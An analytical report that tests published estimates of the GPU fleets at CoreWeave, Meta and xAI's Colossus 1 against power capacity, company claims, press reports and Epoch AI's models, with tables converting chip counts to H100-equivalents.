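CoreWeave also owned chips that were waiting for power at the end of 2025, and power figures don't include them. There were probably few, since CoreWeave said in its prospectus that it typically orders systems only after a customer has signed a contract for them, and that it can put new chips into service as little as two weeks after receiving them.

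Epoch AI estimates this stock from the company's plans. CoreWeave expected to have about 1.7 GW of power by the end of 2026, an increase of 850 MW. It planned to spend roughly 17 to 23 percent of the year's capital budget in the first quarter, so Epoch AI assumes the same share of the new power, 145 to 200 MW, would arrive by March. With a lag of five weeks, CoreWeave would already have bought the chips for the first five weeks of the quarter, about 40 percent of the quarter's total.

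The published result contains an error. Epoch AI writes that this step adds 79,000 GPUs to the 249,000 from 2023 and 2024 and the 247,000 from 2025. These add up to 575,000, but the page gives a total of about 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100e.

The 79,000 is probably the mistake. It matches the number of chips needed for the whole first quarter, since about 172 MW, the middle of Epoch AI's range, would supply 79,000 GPUs with 2,180 watts each, a typical figure for a mix of B200s and B300s. Forty percent of 79,000 is about 32,000. Adding that to the 44,200 GPUs from 2023, the 197,000 from 2024 and the 247,000 from 2025 gives 520,000, leaving out the surviving chips from 2022. The H100e figures also suggest that 79,000 is too high, because they rise by only 71,000 when Epoch AI adds the unpowered chips, while 79,000 Blackwells would have added almost 200,000. The model therefore seems to have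 produced the total of 520,000, and about 6 percent of those GPUs did not yet have power.

### Active and contracted power in 2026

CoreWeave's *1Q26 Results* (2026) put active power at more than 1 GW at the end of March. This implies an increase of roughly 150 MW, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the quarter. Active power then grew by nearly 500 MW in the second quarter, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion* (2026), and by about 200 MW in the third, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). By the end of September, CoreWeave had passed the 1.7 GW it had once expected for December.

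If all the power added in 2026 went to B200s or B300s, it could support 376,000 to 409,000 GPUs. Adding the 497,000 from the end of 2025 gives a ceiling of about 900,000 GPUs running at CoreWeave. This ceiling is rough because the company has also started to install Nvidia's newer Rubin racks, which need different amounts of power. It probably hasn't retired many old chips to make room, since its managers said that Hopper and older GPUs rented for 30 to 50 percent more in the third quarter than in the second.

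CoreWeave reports a much larger figure as well, its contracted power, which includes sites that are not yet running:

| End of | Active power | Contracted power | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 360 MW | 1.3 GW | 28% |
| March 2025 | 420 MW | 1.6 GW | 26% |
| September 2025 | 590 MW | 2.9 GW | 20% |
| March 2026 | 1 GW | 3.5 GW | 29% |
| June 2026 | 1.5 GW | 3.7 GW | 41% |
| September 2026 | 1.7 GW | 4.6 GW | 37% |

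An analyst who treated contracted power as active power in September 2026 would overestimate CoreWeave's running chips by a factor of 2.7. Contracted power is better evidence of what the company will have later. CoreWeave had 1.3 GW under contract in December 2024, and its active power passed that level 15 to 18 months later. Active power took about as long to pass the March 2025 contracted figure. It will take longer to reach the 2.9 GW that was under contract in September 2025, since the company's target for the end of 2026, 15 months later, is only a little over 1.85 GW.

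In November 2026, CoreWeave did not raise its target for power by December, even though it had brought equipment deliveries forward. Its capital spending in the third quarter was $14.5 billion, above the $11.5 billion to $13.5 billion it had planned. Because equipment was arriving early and the power target had not risen, a larger share of its chips was probably waiting for electricity than at the end of 2025.

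## Meta's 600,000 H100-equivalents and 1.3 million GPUs

Meta runs a much larger GPU fleet than CoreWeave but has published less about it. CoreWeave reported in a regulatory filing how many GPUs it had been running, whereas Meta's best-known figures are year-end targets that Mark Zuckerberg posted on social media in January 2024 and January 2025.

The first post set a target of 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. Zuckerberg said Meta would have "almost 600,000 H100s equivalents of compute if you include other GPUs", according to Tom's Hardware. In a video released the same day, he put the number of H100s at "around 350,000" (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Meta repeated both numbers on its next earnings call (Meta, 2024) and in March described the H100s as part of a "portfolio".

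Each version refers to the H100s that Meta would hold in December 2024, regardless of when it had bought them, and none gives the number it would buy during 2024.

### A stock reported as a purchase

Much of the press reported a purchase anyway. APH Networks' *Zuckerberg's Meta Is Spending Billions to Buy 350,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs*, a repost of a PCMag article, included Zuckerberg's "going to have" quote beneath that headline. TechPowerUp's *Meta Will Acquire 350,000 H100 GPUs* (2024) reported that the H100s would come "on top of the existing GPUs" and treated the other 250,000 H100e as Meta's existing fleet. Two months later, ITPro's *Meta unveils two new GPU clusters used to train its Llama 3* reported that Meta was acquiring an "extra" 350,000.

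Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, mixed the two readings. He wrote that Meta "is purchasing" the chips, then that it would have 350,000 of them "online in its datacenters", though Zuckerberg had not said they would be online. Other outlets kept to the original meaning. Reuters' *Meta bringing together AI research and product teams* (2024) wrote that Meta "planned to have" the H100s, and PC Gamer's *Meta's insatiable appetite for Nvidia AI chips* noted that 350,000 was more than double the 150,000 Meta had reportedly already bought.

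The wording matters because Omdia had estimated that Meta would receive 150,000 H100s in 2023. If it did, Meta needed another 200,000 to reach a stock of 350,000. If it instead bought 350,000 more, it would end 2024 with 500,000.

Extrapolating from Meta's purchases gives very different world totals under the two readings. Analysts' estimates of Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024 average 11 percent. If Meta bought the same share of Hopper chips, purchases of 350,000 would imply that Nvidia sold about 3.2 million that year, while purchases of 200,000 would imply about 1.8 million. Epoch AI's estimate, based on Nvidia's revenue, is about 2.7 million.

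Epoch AI treats the plan as a purchase and writes that Meta planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers in 2024, which would be about 12.5 percent of the 2.7 million. If the 350,000 was a stock, this can't be right, because Meta would have had to start the year with only 10,000 H100s. But Meta (2025) wrote that in late 2023 it had built two clusters of about 24,000 H100s each, which alone held 49,152 chips.

| H100s held at the end of 2023 | Purchases needed in 2024 to hold 350,000 | Share of 2.7 million Hoppers |
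|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (implied by Epoch AI's reading) | 340,000 | About 12.5% |
| 49,152 (the two clusters alone) | 301,000 | 11.1% |
| 150,000 (Omdia's estimate) | 200,000 | 7.4% |

Epoch AI's figure is close to the 11 percent in analysts' estimates, but Meta's plan supports those estimates much less than this match suggests if the target was for Meta's total stock of chips. In that case, Meta could have met the target with a share well below 11 percent, or comfortably beaten it with a share of 11 percent.

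### Did Meta reach 350,000 H100s?

Omdia's later figures suggest that it did. In December 2024, Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft bought twice as many Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reported Omdia's estimate that Meta bought 224,000 Hoppers that year. Adding the 150,000 from 2023 gives 374,000, slightly above the target. The 2024 purchases are only 8.3 percent of Epoch AI's total for that year.

This is an inference from two uncertain numbers. Omdia made its 2023 estimate before the year was over. Thurrott's *Microsoft and Meta to Receive 3x as Many Nvidia GPUs* reported that the two companies were "on track" to receive 150,000 H100s by December. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* reported that each had "procured" as many as 150,000, and by January Kahn was citing the number as chips Meta had received. No new evidence seems to have appeared between these reports. Still,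 the estimate could be somewhat too high without changing the result, because with 224,000 Hoppers in 2024, Meta needed only 126,000 from the year before to reach 350,000.

The 2024 figure may be too low. Omdia's total for Nvidia's sales that year is well below Epoch AI's, and Epoch AI suggests that Omdia may have counted only part of the year. Epoch AI therefore uses only the proportions between Omdia's figures for Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and scales their combined share to 45 percent of Nvidia's revenue. This gives Meta 8.4 percent of total revenue, or about 9.5 percent of data center revenue. At 9.5 percent, Meta would have bought nearly 260,000 of the 2.7 million Hoppers, bringing its stock to about 400,000.

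Omdia's 2024 count also includes H200s, so Meta may have had fewer than 350,000 H100s, the model Zuckerberg named. This hardly affects estimates of computing power, since Epoch AI gives the two models the same weight.

Long delivery times make the target more credible. In late 2023, Omdia put the wait for GPU servers at up to 52 weeks, so Meta had probably already ordered many of the remaining H100s when Zuckerberg announced the target.

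Meta's large clusters, including two from 2023, account for part of the total. Zuckerberg announced that Meta was training Llama 4 on another cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, according to TweakTown's *Meta using over 100,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs for Llama 4*. Epoch AI dates this cluster to late 2024. Meta later put its size at 129,000 H100s and said it had emptied five data center buildings to make room.

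The chip counts are consistent with the power available in each building. Each of the first two clusters had 24,576 chips and used all the power in one building. The later 129,000 chips were spread across five buildings, or about 25,800 per building, which is close to the earlier count. At the 1,472 watts per H100 derived from CoreWeave's filing, each building would need 36 to 38 megawatts. Meta describes the usual supply as in the low tens of megawatts.

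Epoch AI is unsure whether Meta merged the two earlier clusters into the larger one. If Meta kept them separate, the three held about 178,000 H100s, or half of the 350,000 target. If it merged them, the total was 129,000, or 37 percent. The emptied buildings make separate clusters more likely, because the first two had their own buildings, but Meta could have moved the chips. Either way, the clusters give only a minimum, well short of the target. Meta spreads most of its other GPUs over dozens of sites and uses many of those GPUs to choose posts and advertisements for its apps.

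Epoch AI found no confirmation from Meta that it had met the target. Wes Bland, a research scientist at Meta, came closest to confirming it in August 2025, when he wrote on a slide for a computer networking conference, "Just our NVIDIA GPU portfolio is over 600K H100 equivalents overall" (Bland (2025), *AI Infra at Meta*). Converge Digest's *HOTI25* reported that Meta's fleet "now exceeds" that number.

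This is weak evidence about December 2024. Bland cited the March 2024 post, which contains only the target, so he may have been repeating the target as if Meta had already reached it. He also applied the 600,000 to Nvidia chips alone, though Zuckerberg had included other GPUs. If the slide was accurate, it was probably well out of date, since Epoch AI's estimates imply that Meta had around 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips by August 2025, assuming steady growth over the year.

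### Testing the 600,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI puts Meta's total at the end of 2024 at roughly 500,000 to 800,000 H100e. Meta's target of almost 600,000 falls within that range, but the range is wide enough that Meta could have missed the target by 15 percent or beaten it by a third and still been within it.

The range is wide partly because it covers both chips that Meta owned and chips that it was running. In its more detailed model, Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 829,000 H100e (90 percent range 658,000 to 1.05 million) and was running 562,000 (range 368,000 to 778,000). Meta's target of 600,000 is below the whole range for chips owned but close to the central estimate for chips running. Meta roughly hit its target if Zuckerberg meant computing power in operation. If he meant chips owned, as his wording suggests, either Meta beat the target by a wide margin or Epoch AI's estimate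 is too high.

Omdia's counts support the second explanation. *Some stats on AMD vs NVDA AI processors*, a forum post that reproduces a press article, gives Omdia's estimate that Meta took 173,000 AMD chips in 2024. Epoch AI, which relies on Omdia for data on AMD's customers, puts Meta's AMD fleet at about 220,000 H100e. Adding Omdia's 374,000 Hoppers gives 594,000 H100e, close to the 600,000 Zuckerberg had forecast.

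The comparison leaves out Meta's older Nvidia chips, such as the 16,000 A100s in a supercomputer it described in 2022. Omdia may also have considered Meta's public target when making its estimates, in which case the agreement proves little.

Epoch AI's total is higher because it credits Meta with 603,000 H100e of Nvidia chips, 229,000 more than Omdia's count of Meta's Hoppers. Older chips can't easily account for the difference, because an A100 counts for about a third of an H100 and Meta would have needed around 700,000 of them. Epoch AI and Omdia probably disagree about how many Hoppers Meta bought, and Meta has published nothing that settles the question.

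### The 2025 target of 1.3 million GPUs

Zuckerberg announced Meta's next target on Facebook in January 2025. The company would bring online "~1GW of compute" that year and end it with "more than 1.3 million GPUs" (quoted in TipRanks, *Meta to spend up to $65B in capex this year on AI*). On an earnings call a few days later, he spoke of "almost a gigawatt of capacity" (transcript published with Steiner, 2025, *Zuckerberg says he's focused on growing Facebook's 'cultural influence'*).

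The 1.3 million figure was again a stock, and Data Center Dynamics correctly reported it as a fleet. Zuckerberg's post also mentioned a planned data center of more than 2 gigawatts in Louisiana. The headline of Shilov's *Meta to build 2GW data center*, in Tom's Hardware, wrongly placed "over 1.3 million Nvidia AI GPUs" there. Construction was due to continue until 2030, so the site could not have held the 2025 fleet. Zuckerberg also had not said that all the GPUs would be Nvidia's.

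Zuckerberg also did not say how many GPUs Meta was starting from. Nolan (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI engineer to help with coding tasks*, could compare the new number only with Meta's "2024 goals", and Meta did not immediately answer Fortune's request for details.

The gigawatt gives a rough estimate of how many GPUs Meta started with. Meta's racks use about 140 kilowatts for 72 Blackwell GPUs, or 1,944 watts each, so a gigawatt of IT power could run at most about 514,000 of them, or 679,000 H100s. To finish with 1.3 million, Meta would have needed between 620,000 and 790,000 GPUs of all kinds at the end of 2024. Omdia's figures for Hopper and AMD chips add up to 547,000, and A100s and other older GPUs could make up the rest. The starting fleet could have been smaller if the 1.3 million included chips still waiting for power.

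Meta's two targets use different units, and Epoch AI's estimates are all in H100e:

| End of year | Meta's target | Owned (90% range) | Running (90% range) | Operational share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Almost 600,000 H100e | 829,000 (658,000 to 1.05 million) | 562,000 (368,000 to 778,000) | 68% |
| 2025 | More than 1.3 million GPUs | 2.31 million (1.87 to 2.84 million) | 1.72 million (1.31 to 2.29 million) | 74% |

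A fleet of 1.3 million GPUs would equal 1.3 million H100e if they were all H100s, but 3.3 million if they were all GB200s. Meta's fleet mixed Hoppers, Blackwells, AMD chips and older models, so the second row doesn't show that Meta beat its target by a million chips.

To compare the figures, an analyst has to convert H100e back into chip counts. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Meta's Nvidia fleet grew by about 1.24 million H100e in 2025. If Meta's new Nvidia chips averaged 2.15 H100e each, as CoreWeave's did that year in Epoch AI's model, Meta added about 575,000 of them. Meta's AMD fleet grew by 238,000 H100e. That is 187,000 chips if they were as fast as the ones from 2024, at about 1.27 H100e each, and fewer if Meta bought newer models.

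Adding these 762,000 chips to Omdia's 547,000 gives 1.31 million. The total would be 1.54 million if almost all of the 603,000 H100e that Epoch AI assigns to Meta's Nvidia fleet at the end of 2024 were Hoppers. Meta therefore probably owned the 1.3 million GPUs it had promised, but it may not have been running that many. According to Epoch AI, about 590,000 H100e of its fleet were not yet in operation. If these were mostly the newest chips, they amounted to about 270,000 GPUs, which leaves 1.04 to 1.27 million running.

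The operational shares in the table depend on the deployment lag that Epoch AI assumes, and Meta did not report them. The share for 2025 could be anywhere from 62 to 91 percent.

Meta's engineering post gives some evidence of a short lag. Meta's older data centers lack building-wide liquid cooling, so the company put four cooling racks around each pair of Blackwell racks instead of waiting for new buildings. It also put part of its next large cluster, Prometheus in Ohio, in weatherproof tents. However, the heating problems that delayed many Blackwell racks in early 2025 may have affected Meta too.

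Zuckerberg's gigawatt target provides a check that doesn't depend on counting chips. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's running fleet grew by about 1.16 million H100e in 2025. That growth would need 1.07 gigawatts at the ratio in Epoch AI's CoreWeave model, 1,086 H100e per megawatt of new capacity, and 1.34 gigawatts at the ratio for OpenAI's Abilene site. Epoch AI derived Meta's fleet from shares of chip sales and did not use the power target, so the agreement between them is useful evidence that both are about right.

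### What the spending can show

Zuckerberg planned capital spending of $60–65 billion for 2025, compared with $38–40 billion in 2024. Meta spent $72 billion. The higher spending makes it less likely that the company cut back its chip purchases, although the money also paid for buildings and for equipment it would not use until later.

Early orders support the same conclusion. Epoch AI cites a January 2025 report by The Information that Meta, like Microsoft, Amazon and Google, had ordered Blackwell racks worth $10 billion or more. At a little under $50,000 per GPU, including networking, that would pay for at least 200,000 GPUs, more than a third of the 575,000 Nvidia chips that Meta seems to have added. Buyers later canceled or delayed some of the orders because the racks overheated.

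Capital spending is less useful for working out exact chip counts. Epoch AI used it to estimate that Meta accounted for about 13 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. That revenue was roughly $200 billion, so Meta's share was about $26 billion, or 36 percent of the company's capital spending. In 2024, about 30 percent of Meta's capital spending went to Nvidia.

But Epoch AI also sketched a second model, which estimates Meta's Nvidia purchases from its total spending and gave a share of about 11 percent. Using that share would lower Meta's Nvidia additions in 2025 by about 190,000 H100e, bringing its total to 2.12 million. That total is within Epoch AI's range, so switching models changes the estimate by less than the uncertainty Epoch AI already allows for.

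### Which part of the fleet trains frontier models

Meta's fleet is a poor measure of the computing power behind its most advanced AI models. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops them, had 996,000 H100e at the end of 2025, with a range of 606,000 to 1.64 million. That is a little over half of the chips Meta was running, plus about 91,000 H100e that it may have rented. Meta's other chips were used mostly to recommend posts and advertisements. The estimate for the division at the end of 2024 is 248,000 H100e.

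The split between recommendation systems and other AI work is largely a guess. Meta told investors in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but that includes spending unrelated to AI. In Epoch AI's example, if 70 percent of the spending went to AI and the core business took 51 percent of the total, recommendation systems might have received only 30 percent of the AI spending. The 100,000-H100 cluster is firmer evidence for 2024, because Meta said it would train frontier models on it. Even so, Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025, used only 32,000 H100s.

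Meta also designs its own chip, MTIA. According to Epoch AI, Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of these chips, mainly for advertising. Epoch AI leaves them out of its totals, and Zuckerberg's targets probably don't include them either, since the targets refer to GPUs.

### Disclosures in 2026

Meta's newer announcements are larger and less specific. In January 2026, Zuckerberg announced Meta Compute, a "top-level initiative" under Meta's most senior executives to expand the company's infrastructure, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Why Meta is positioning itself as an AI infrastructure giant*. In February, Meta and Nvidia announced a multiyear deal for "millions" of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs.

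"Millions" is too vague to base an estimate on. Two million chips would equal about 5 million H100e if they were GB200s, or nearly 18 million if they were Rubins. Even the lower figure is more than twice what Meta owned at the end of 2025. The deal also covers several years of Nvidia deliveries, so it is little help in estimating Meta's fleet on any given date. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate still relies on shares of Nvidia's and AMD's sales, not on a count from Meta.

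Meta's financial commitments are more precise, but they cover more than chips. At the end of 2025, it reported non-cancelable contracts worth $30 billion for 2026, falling to about $20 billion a year in 2029 and 2030. These include rented computing power. In 2025, Meta agreed to rent capacity from CoreWeave for $14.2 billion and reportedly made similar deals with Google, Oracle and Nebius, another neocloud.

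Probably little of this capacity was running by the end of 2025. CoreWeave's chief executive said that Meta's capacity would come online in 2026, and Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's accounts that Meta was paying the company at most $800 million a year in early 2026, about a third of the eventual rate. As these contracts grow, any new count from Meta could include chips that CoreWeave or Google also counts. Other companies' counts could also include Meta's chips, since Epoch AI expects that Meta may begin renting some out in 2026.

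## xAI's first Colossus site: 100,000 H100s in 2024

xAI put its first 100,000 H100s in a single building, a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, whereas Meta spreads its GPUs over dozens of data centers. Musk called the machine Colossus, and the site became Colossus 1 once xAI had started a second one. Outsiders could test Musk's claims soon after he made them by photographing the generators in the yard and asking the public utility how much electricity it supplied. According to The Information, employees of a competing data center company flew over the building to photograph its turbines and look for signs of how xAI cooled the servers.

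The project moved much faster than Musk had first planned. Gardizy reported in *Musk Plans xAI Supercomputer, Dubbed ‘Gigafactory of Compute’* that Musk told investors in May 2024 he wanted the supercomputer running by the fall of 2025.

### The claims of July and September 2024

On July 22, 2024, Musk posted that training had started at about 4:20 that morning. He wrote that the cluster, "with 100k liquid-cooled H100s on a single RDMA fabric", was the most powerful AI training cluster in the world (Tom's Hardware, 2024). RDMA (remote direct memory access) lets servers read each other's memory directly, which large training runs need. Musk gave the cluster's size, and many readers took the post to mean that all 100,000 chips were already training.

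Data Center Dynamics (2024) wrote more cautiously that the network would connect "up to" 100,000 GPUs. It reported SemiAnalysis's estimate that xAI had about 32,000 GPUs at the time, with the rest due online by the fourth quarter. It also doubted that training had begun, because engineers need time to debug a new cluster.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis used the site's power supply to estimate how many GPUs it could run. He first noted that the site was drawing only 7 MW from the grid, enough for around 4,000 GPUs, and concluded that Musk's claim was impossible. He raised his estimate after finding 14 mobile generators in satellite images. At 2.5 MW each, they added 35 MW to the 8 MW available from the grid. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk powers new 'World's Fastest AI Data Center'* (2024) explains that the total of 43 MW could run about 32,000 H100s if xAI limited their power a little.

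In his second claim, on September 2, Musk said xAI had brought its "100k H100 training cluster online" in 122 days. Within days, The Information reported that two people with direct knowledge of xAI's chip order and power capacity believed fewer than half of the chips were running, mostly because of limits on power or networking gear. Later that month, Semafor, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that xAI had just brought all 100,000 chips online at the same time.

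Both reports can be right, since xAI had about three weeks to get the remaining chips running. Neither names its sources, and Semafor does not say whether its sources worked for xAI, which had an interest in answering the doubts. "Online" can also describe a cluster running only some of its chips. Even if all 100,000 were running, they may not have been working on one model. The building has four halls of 25,000 GPUs each, and Lockwood mentions rumors that xAI did not design them to run as a single system.

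Nvidia repeated the number in October, when it announced that Colossus comprised 100,000 Hopper GPUs. AleksandarK reproduces the announcement in *NVIDIA Ethernet Networking Accelerates World's Largest AI Supercomputer, Built by xAI*. Supermicro (2024), which provided about half of the racks, gives the same figure in a tour of the site. Nvidia knew how many chips it had sold, so its statement is good evidence that xAI had them, but weaker evidence that they were all running. Both companies were also advertising their products.

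### How many H100s could run on September 2?

Estimates of the power that 100,000 H100s need range from 130 to 155 MW. The lowest comes from the prospectus of SpaceX, which later took over xAI, and the highest from Patel. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* uses a figure of 139 MW of IT power, or 1,390 watts per chip, and the rate derived from CoreWeave's filing gives 147 MW.

The grid could supply only part of this. Slides from the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), list 8 MW of "immediate capacity" at the existing substation, 50 MW by August 1, and a new 150 MW substation in 2025. MLGW's *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024), dated August 10, does not confirm that xAI was receiving the 50 MW.

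Generators had to supply the rest of the site's power. *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (Pearson, Adams, Cupples and colleagues, 2024), a letter from environmental groups to the county health department, reported at least 18 gas turbines at the site on August 26. Four were 16 MW machines, and the other 14 reportedly produced 2.5 MW each, for a total of 99 MW. Three more turbines appeared to be on site but not yet operating. They would have added 48 MW if they were the larger model and xAI started them within the week.

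The ceiling for September 2 is the total power divided by 1,390 watts. The last column assumes that cooling and electrical losses add 30 percent to the computing equipment's power draw.

| Grid | Generators | Total | Maximum H100s, ignoring cooling | Maximum H100s, with cooling and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 MW | 99 MW | 107 MW | 77,000 | 59,000 |
| 50 MW | 99 MW | 149 MW | 107,000 | 82,000 |
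| 8 MW | 147 MW | 155 MW | 112,000 | 86,000 |
| 50 MW | 147 MW | 197 MW | 142,000 | 109,000 |

With cooling included, xAI could have run all 100,000 chips at full power only in the last case, which requires both the larger grid supply and the three extra turbines. In the second case, it could have run about 97,000 if the building was very efficient, with cooling and losses adding only 10 percent. Musk's claim was probably premature if he meant that every chip was running. But even the lowest limit, 59,000, is more than half of the chips, so the power figures alone don't confirm The Information's report either. A shortage of networking gear could have kept the number of running chips lower.

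To run everything at once by late September, xAI would have needed the 50 MW from the grid, more turbines or both. It did add turbines at some point, since it eventually used as many as 35 at the site, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI’s Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi*. Semafor's report is plausible on this evidence.

xAI could not have relied on the new substation that year. The board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal company that supplies MLGW, approved the request only in November. Industrial News' *TVA approves Elon Musk’s controversial data centre plan for more power* (2024) puts the approved supply at 150 MW. As a condition, xAI agreed to install batteries and show that it could cut its consumption within 30 minutes of a request from TVA, as Louisville Public Media (2024) reported.

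The approved power took at least four months to arrive, so an analyst who counted it from the date of approval would have counted it too early. In January 2025, MLGW's chief executive told the city council that the utility was still working on the first 150 MW, which required a substation and a transmission line, according to Fortune (2025). Satellite images from March 6 show the new substation almost connected, and MLGW (2025) confirmed that xAI was receiving the full 150 MW by May 5.

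### From 100,000 to 230,000 chips

In his September post, Musk also promised to double Colossus "to 200k (50k H200s) in a few months". The figure in brackets was the number of H200s among the 200,000 chips, so xAI also had to add 50,000 H100s. Fortune treated each H200 as roughly twice as powerful as an H100 and took the post to mean that 50,000 H200s would double the site's computing power. But an H200 counts as one H100e, so adding 50,000 would have brought the site to only 150,000 H100e.

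Sources disagree about when the site doubled to 200,000 chips. Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis* gives 200,000 as of December 4, 2024, but a second article by Fortune (2025), from January 7, still gave 100,000. Epoch AI dates the doubling to February 17, 2025, about when Musk said it happened. On that day xAI reported "running jobs with 150K+ GPUs", which leaves up to a quarter of the 200,000 unaccounted for.

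The dates also affect estimates for the end of 2024. If the count rose steadily from 100,000 chips on September 2 to 200,000 on February 17, 2025, it was about 171,000 on December 31, close to the 167,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates xAI was running at its own site. If xAI had already reached 200,000 by December 4, Epoch AI's estimate would be about 33,000 too low.

The table sets the claims beside Epoch AI's estimates and the evidence from other sources.

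| Date | Claim by Musk or xAI | Epoch AI's estimate | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 22, 2024 | Training has started on a cluster of 100,000 H100s | 25,000 H100e and 35 MW on August 11 | Power for about 32,000 |
| September 2, 2024 | 100,000 H100s online | 100,000 H100e, 139 MW | Two people with direct knowledge believe fewer than half are running |
| February 17, 2025 | Jobs running on more than 150,000 GPUs | 200,000 H100e, 278 MW | New substation not yet connected |
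| July 22, 2025 | 230,000 GPUs, including 30,000 GB200s | 276,000 H100e, 340 MW | 150 MW from the grid, the rest from generators |
| September 17, 2025 | No new count | 209,000 H100e, 268 MW | Chillers removed, third substation unconnected |
| November 7, 2025 | No new count | 276,000 H100e, 340 MW | Third substation expected by the end of the year |
| May 6, 2026 | Site leased to Anthropic | 276,000 H100e, 340 MW | Anthropic reports over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 MW |

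Epoch AI's estimates match Musk's claims closely, partly because some of them come from him. Its sources for the site include satellite images, permits, utility disclosures and Musk's post with the breakdown of chips. Its timeline lists the full 100,000 chips on September 2, 2024, the day of his announcement, up from an estimated 25,000 three weeks earlier. Its February 2025 entry cites his account of the timing. These entries can't confirm what Musk said, because they would have been wrong in the same way if he had exaggerated.

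The power supply in February 2025 is a more independent but loose check. xAI could draw at most 50 MW from the grid, so it needed at least 228 MW from generators to run 278 MW of computing equipment, not counting cooling. The 18 turbines it had in August 2024 produced 99 MW. If it had all 35 by February, the other 17 added between 43 MW (all small models) and 272 MW (all large models), for a total of 142 to 371 MW. The number of turbines therefore neither supports nor rules out 200,000 running chips.

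*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a study that added up known clusters, still uses the count of 200,000 chips. It lists Colossus as the leading system in March 2025, with hardware worth $7 billion and a power requirement of 300 MW. It projects from past growth that the leading system in 2030 will have two million chips and need 9 GW. An error in the number of running chips would change how much growth this projection seems to require, because that growth is measured from the 200,000 count.

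The next addition was 30,000 GB200s. Musk described the chips in Memphis in an interview on June 17, 2025, according to The Daily Memphian's *Elon Musk talks xAI in Memphis and beyond*, and Epoch AI counts the GB200s as running from July 22. Converting the whole fleet to H100-equivalents takes one line for each type of chip:

150,000 H100s × 1 = 150,000 H100e

50,000 H200s × 1 = 50,000 H100e

30,000 GB200s × 2.53 = 75,900 H100e

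The total is 275,900, which Epoch AI rounds to 276,000. The GB200s are 13 percent of the chips but provide 28 percent of the computing power. They raised the site's IT power by 62 MW, or about 2,070 watts per chip.

### Installed chips that could not all run

In September 2025, Epoch AI lowered its estimate from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e, although xAI had not announced removing any chips. New satellite images showed that xAI had removed some of the air-cooled chillers, which cooled the building's water. Large cooling towers were being built to replace them, but workers were still building beside the towers in October. A third substation looked finished but had no visible connection to the building.

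Epoch AI estimates a site's power partly from the cooling equipment it can see. With fewer chillers, its estimate of the computing equipment that could run fell by 72 MW and its estimate of computing power fell by 24 percent, though the chips were probably still in their racks. In the same month, SemiAnalysis (2025) estimated that the site had about 200,000 H100s and H200s plus 30,000 GB200s, using around 300 MW. That is the full installed fleet of 276,000 H100e, which is 67,000 more than Epoch AI's estimate.

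The drop is an inference. If some of the new towers were already working in September, xAI may have kept more of its chips running than Epoch AI assumed. Still, this estimate relies more on images of the site than on Musk's posts, unlike the estimates for the earlier milestones.

The date of the recovery is less certain. Epoch AI counts all 276,000 chips as running again from November 7 because the third substation was due to start supplying power that fall. MLGW's *2025 xAI Update* (2025) had projected another 150 MW by December at the latest, if TVA approved it. The first image showing the substation connected and all the old chillers disconnected or removed is from February 11, 2026. If the idle chips restarted only in January, Epoch AI's estimate of about 550,000 H100e for all of xAI at the end of 2025 would overstate the chips running by about 14 percent.

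### Later figures from SpaceX and Anthropic

The SpaceX prospectus gives about 100,000 H100s and 130 MW. These figures fit the site in September 2024, but using them for 2026 would leave out more than half of its chips. The two figures imply 1,300 watts per H100, only slightly more than the 1,275 watts per chip that the server alone needs, so 130 MW is probably a little low for the IT power of 100,000 chips running at their full rating.

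In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1 and put the site's later fleet at over 220,000 GPUs, with more than 300 MW of capacity. Epoch AI calls the GPU count slightly different from earlier reports of 230,000 but roughly consistent with them. The gap is at most about 4 percent, and "over 220,000" could also mean 230,000.

Anthropic's figure also suggests that Musk's 30,000 GB200s were individual GPUs rather than superchips, which hold two GPUs each. If he had been counting superchips, the site would have had 260,000 GPUs, or about 352,000 H100e, and Anthropic is unlikely to have described 260,000 as "over 220,000". As a customer renting the whole site, Anthropic had a reason to check the count, although it may have repeated a number from SpaceX.

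### The H100s ordered for Tesla

Chips can also go to a company other than the one that ordered them. In December 2023, before xAI had the Memphis site, Musk had Nvidia send X, his social media company, 12,000 H100s meant for Tesla, his car company. CNBC reported this in June 2024 from an internal Nvidia memo. According to Reuters' *Musk asks Nvidia to ship AI chips booked for Tesla to X* (2024), the memo described the H100s as "shipped" and "originally slated for Tesla". In exchange, Tesla was to get 12,000 H100s that X had ordered for January and June.

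TechSpot reported that Musk confirmed the diversion, explaining that Tesla had nowhere to run the chips and would only have stored them. X could use them sooner, so the swap probably increased the number of chips in operation for a few months.

The exchange did not change the number of chips Nvidia sold. But until the replacements arrived, an analyst who assigned the original order to Tesla would have overcounted Tesla's chips by up to 12,000 and undercounted X's by the same amount. That is a large error for Tesla, which had 35,000 active H100s in April 2024, according to Musk, though it would be a small one for a company of Meta's size.

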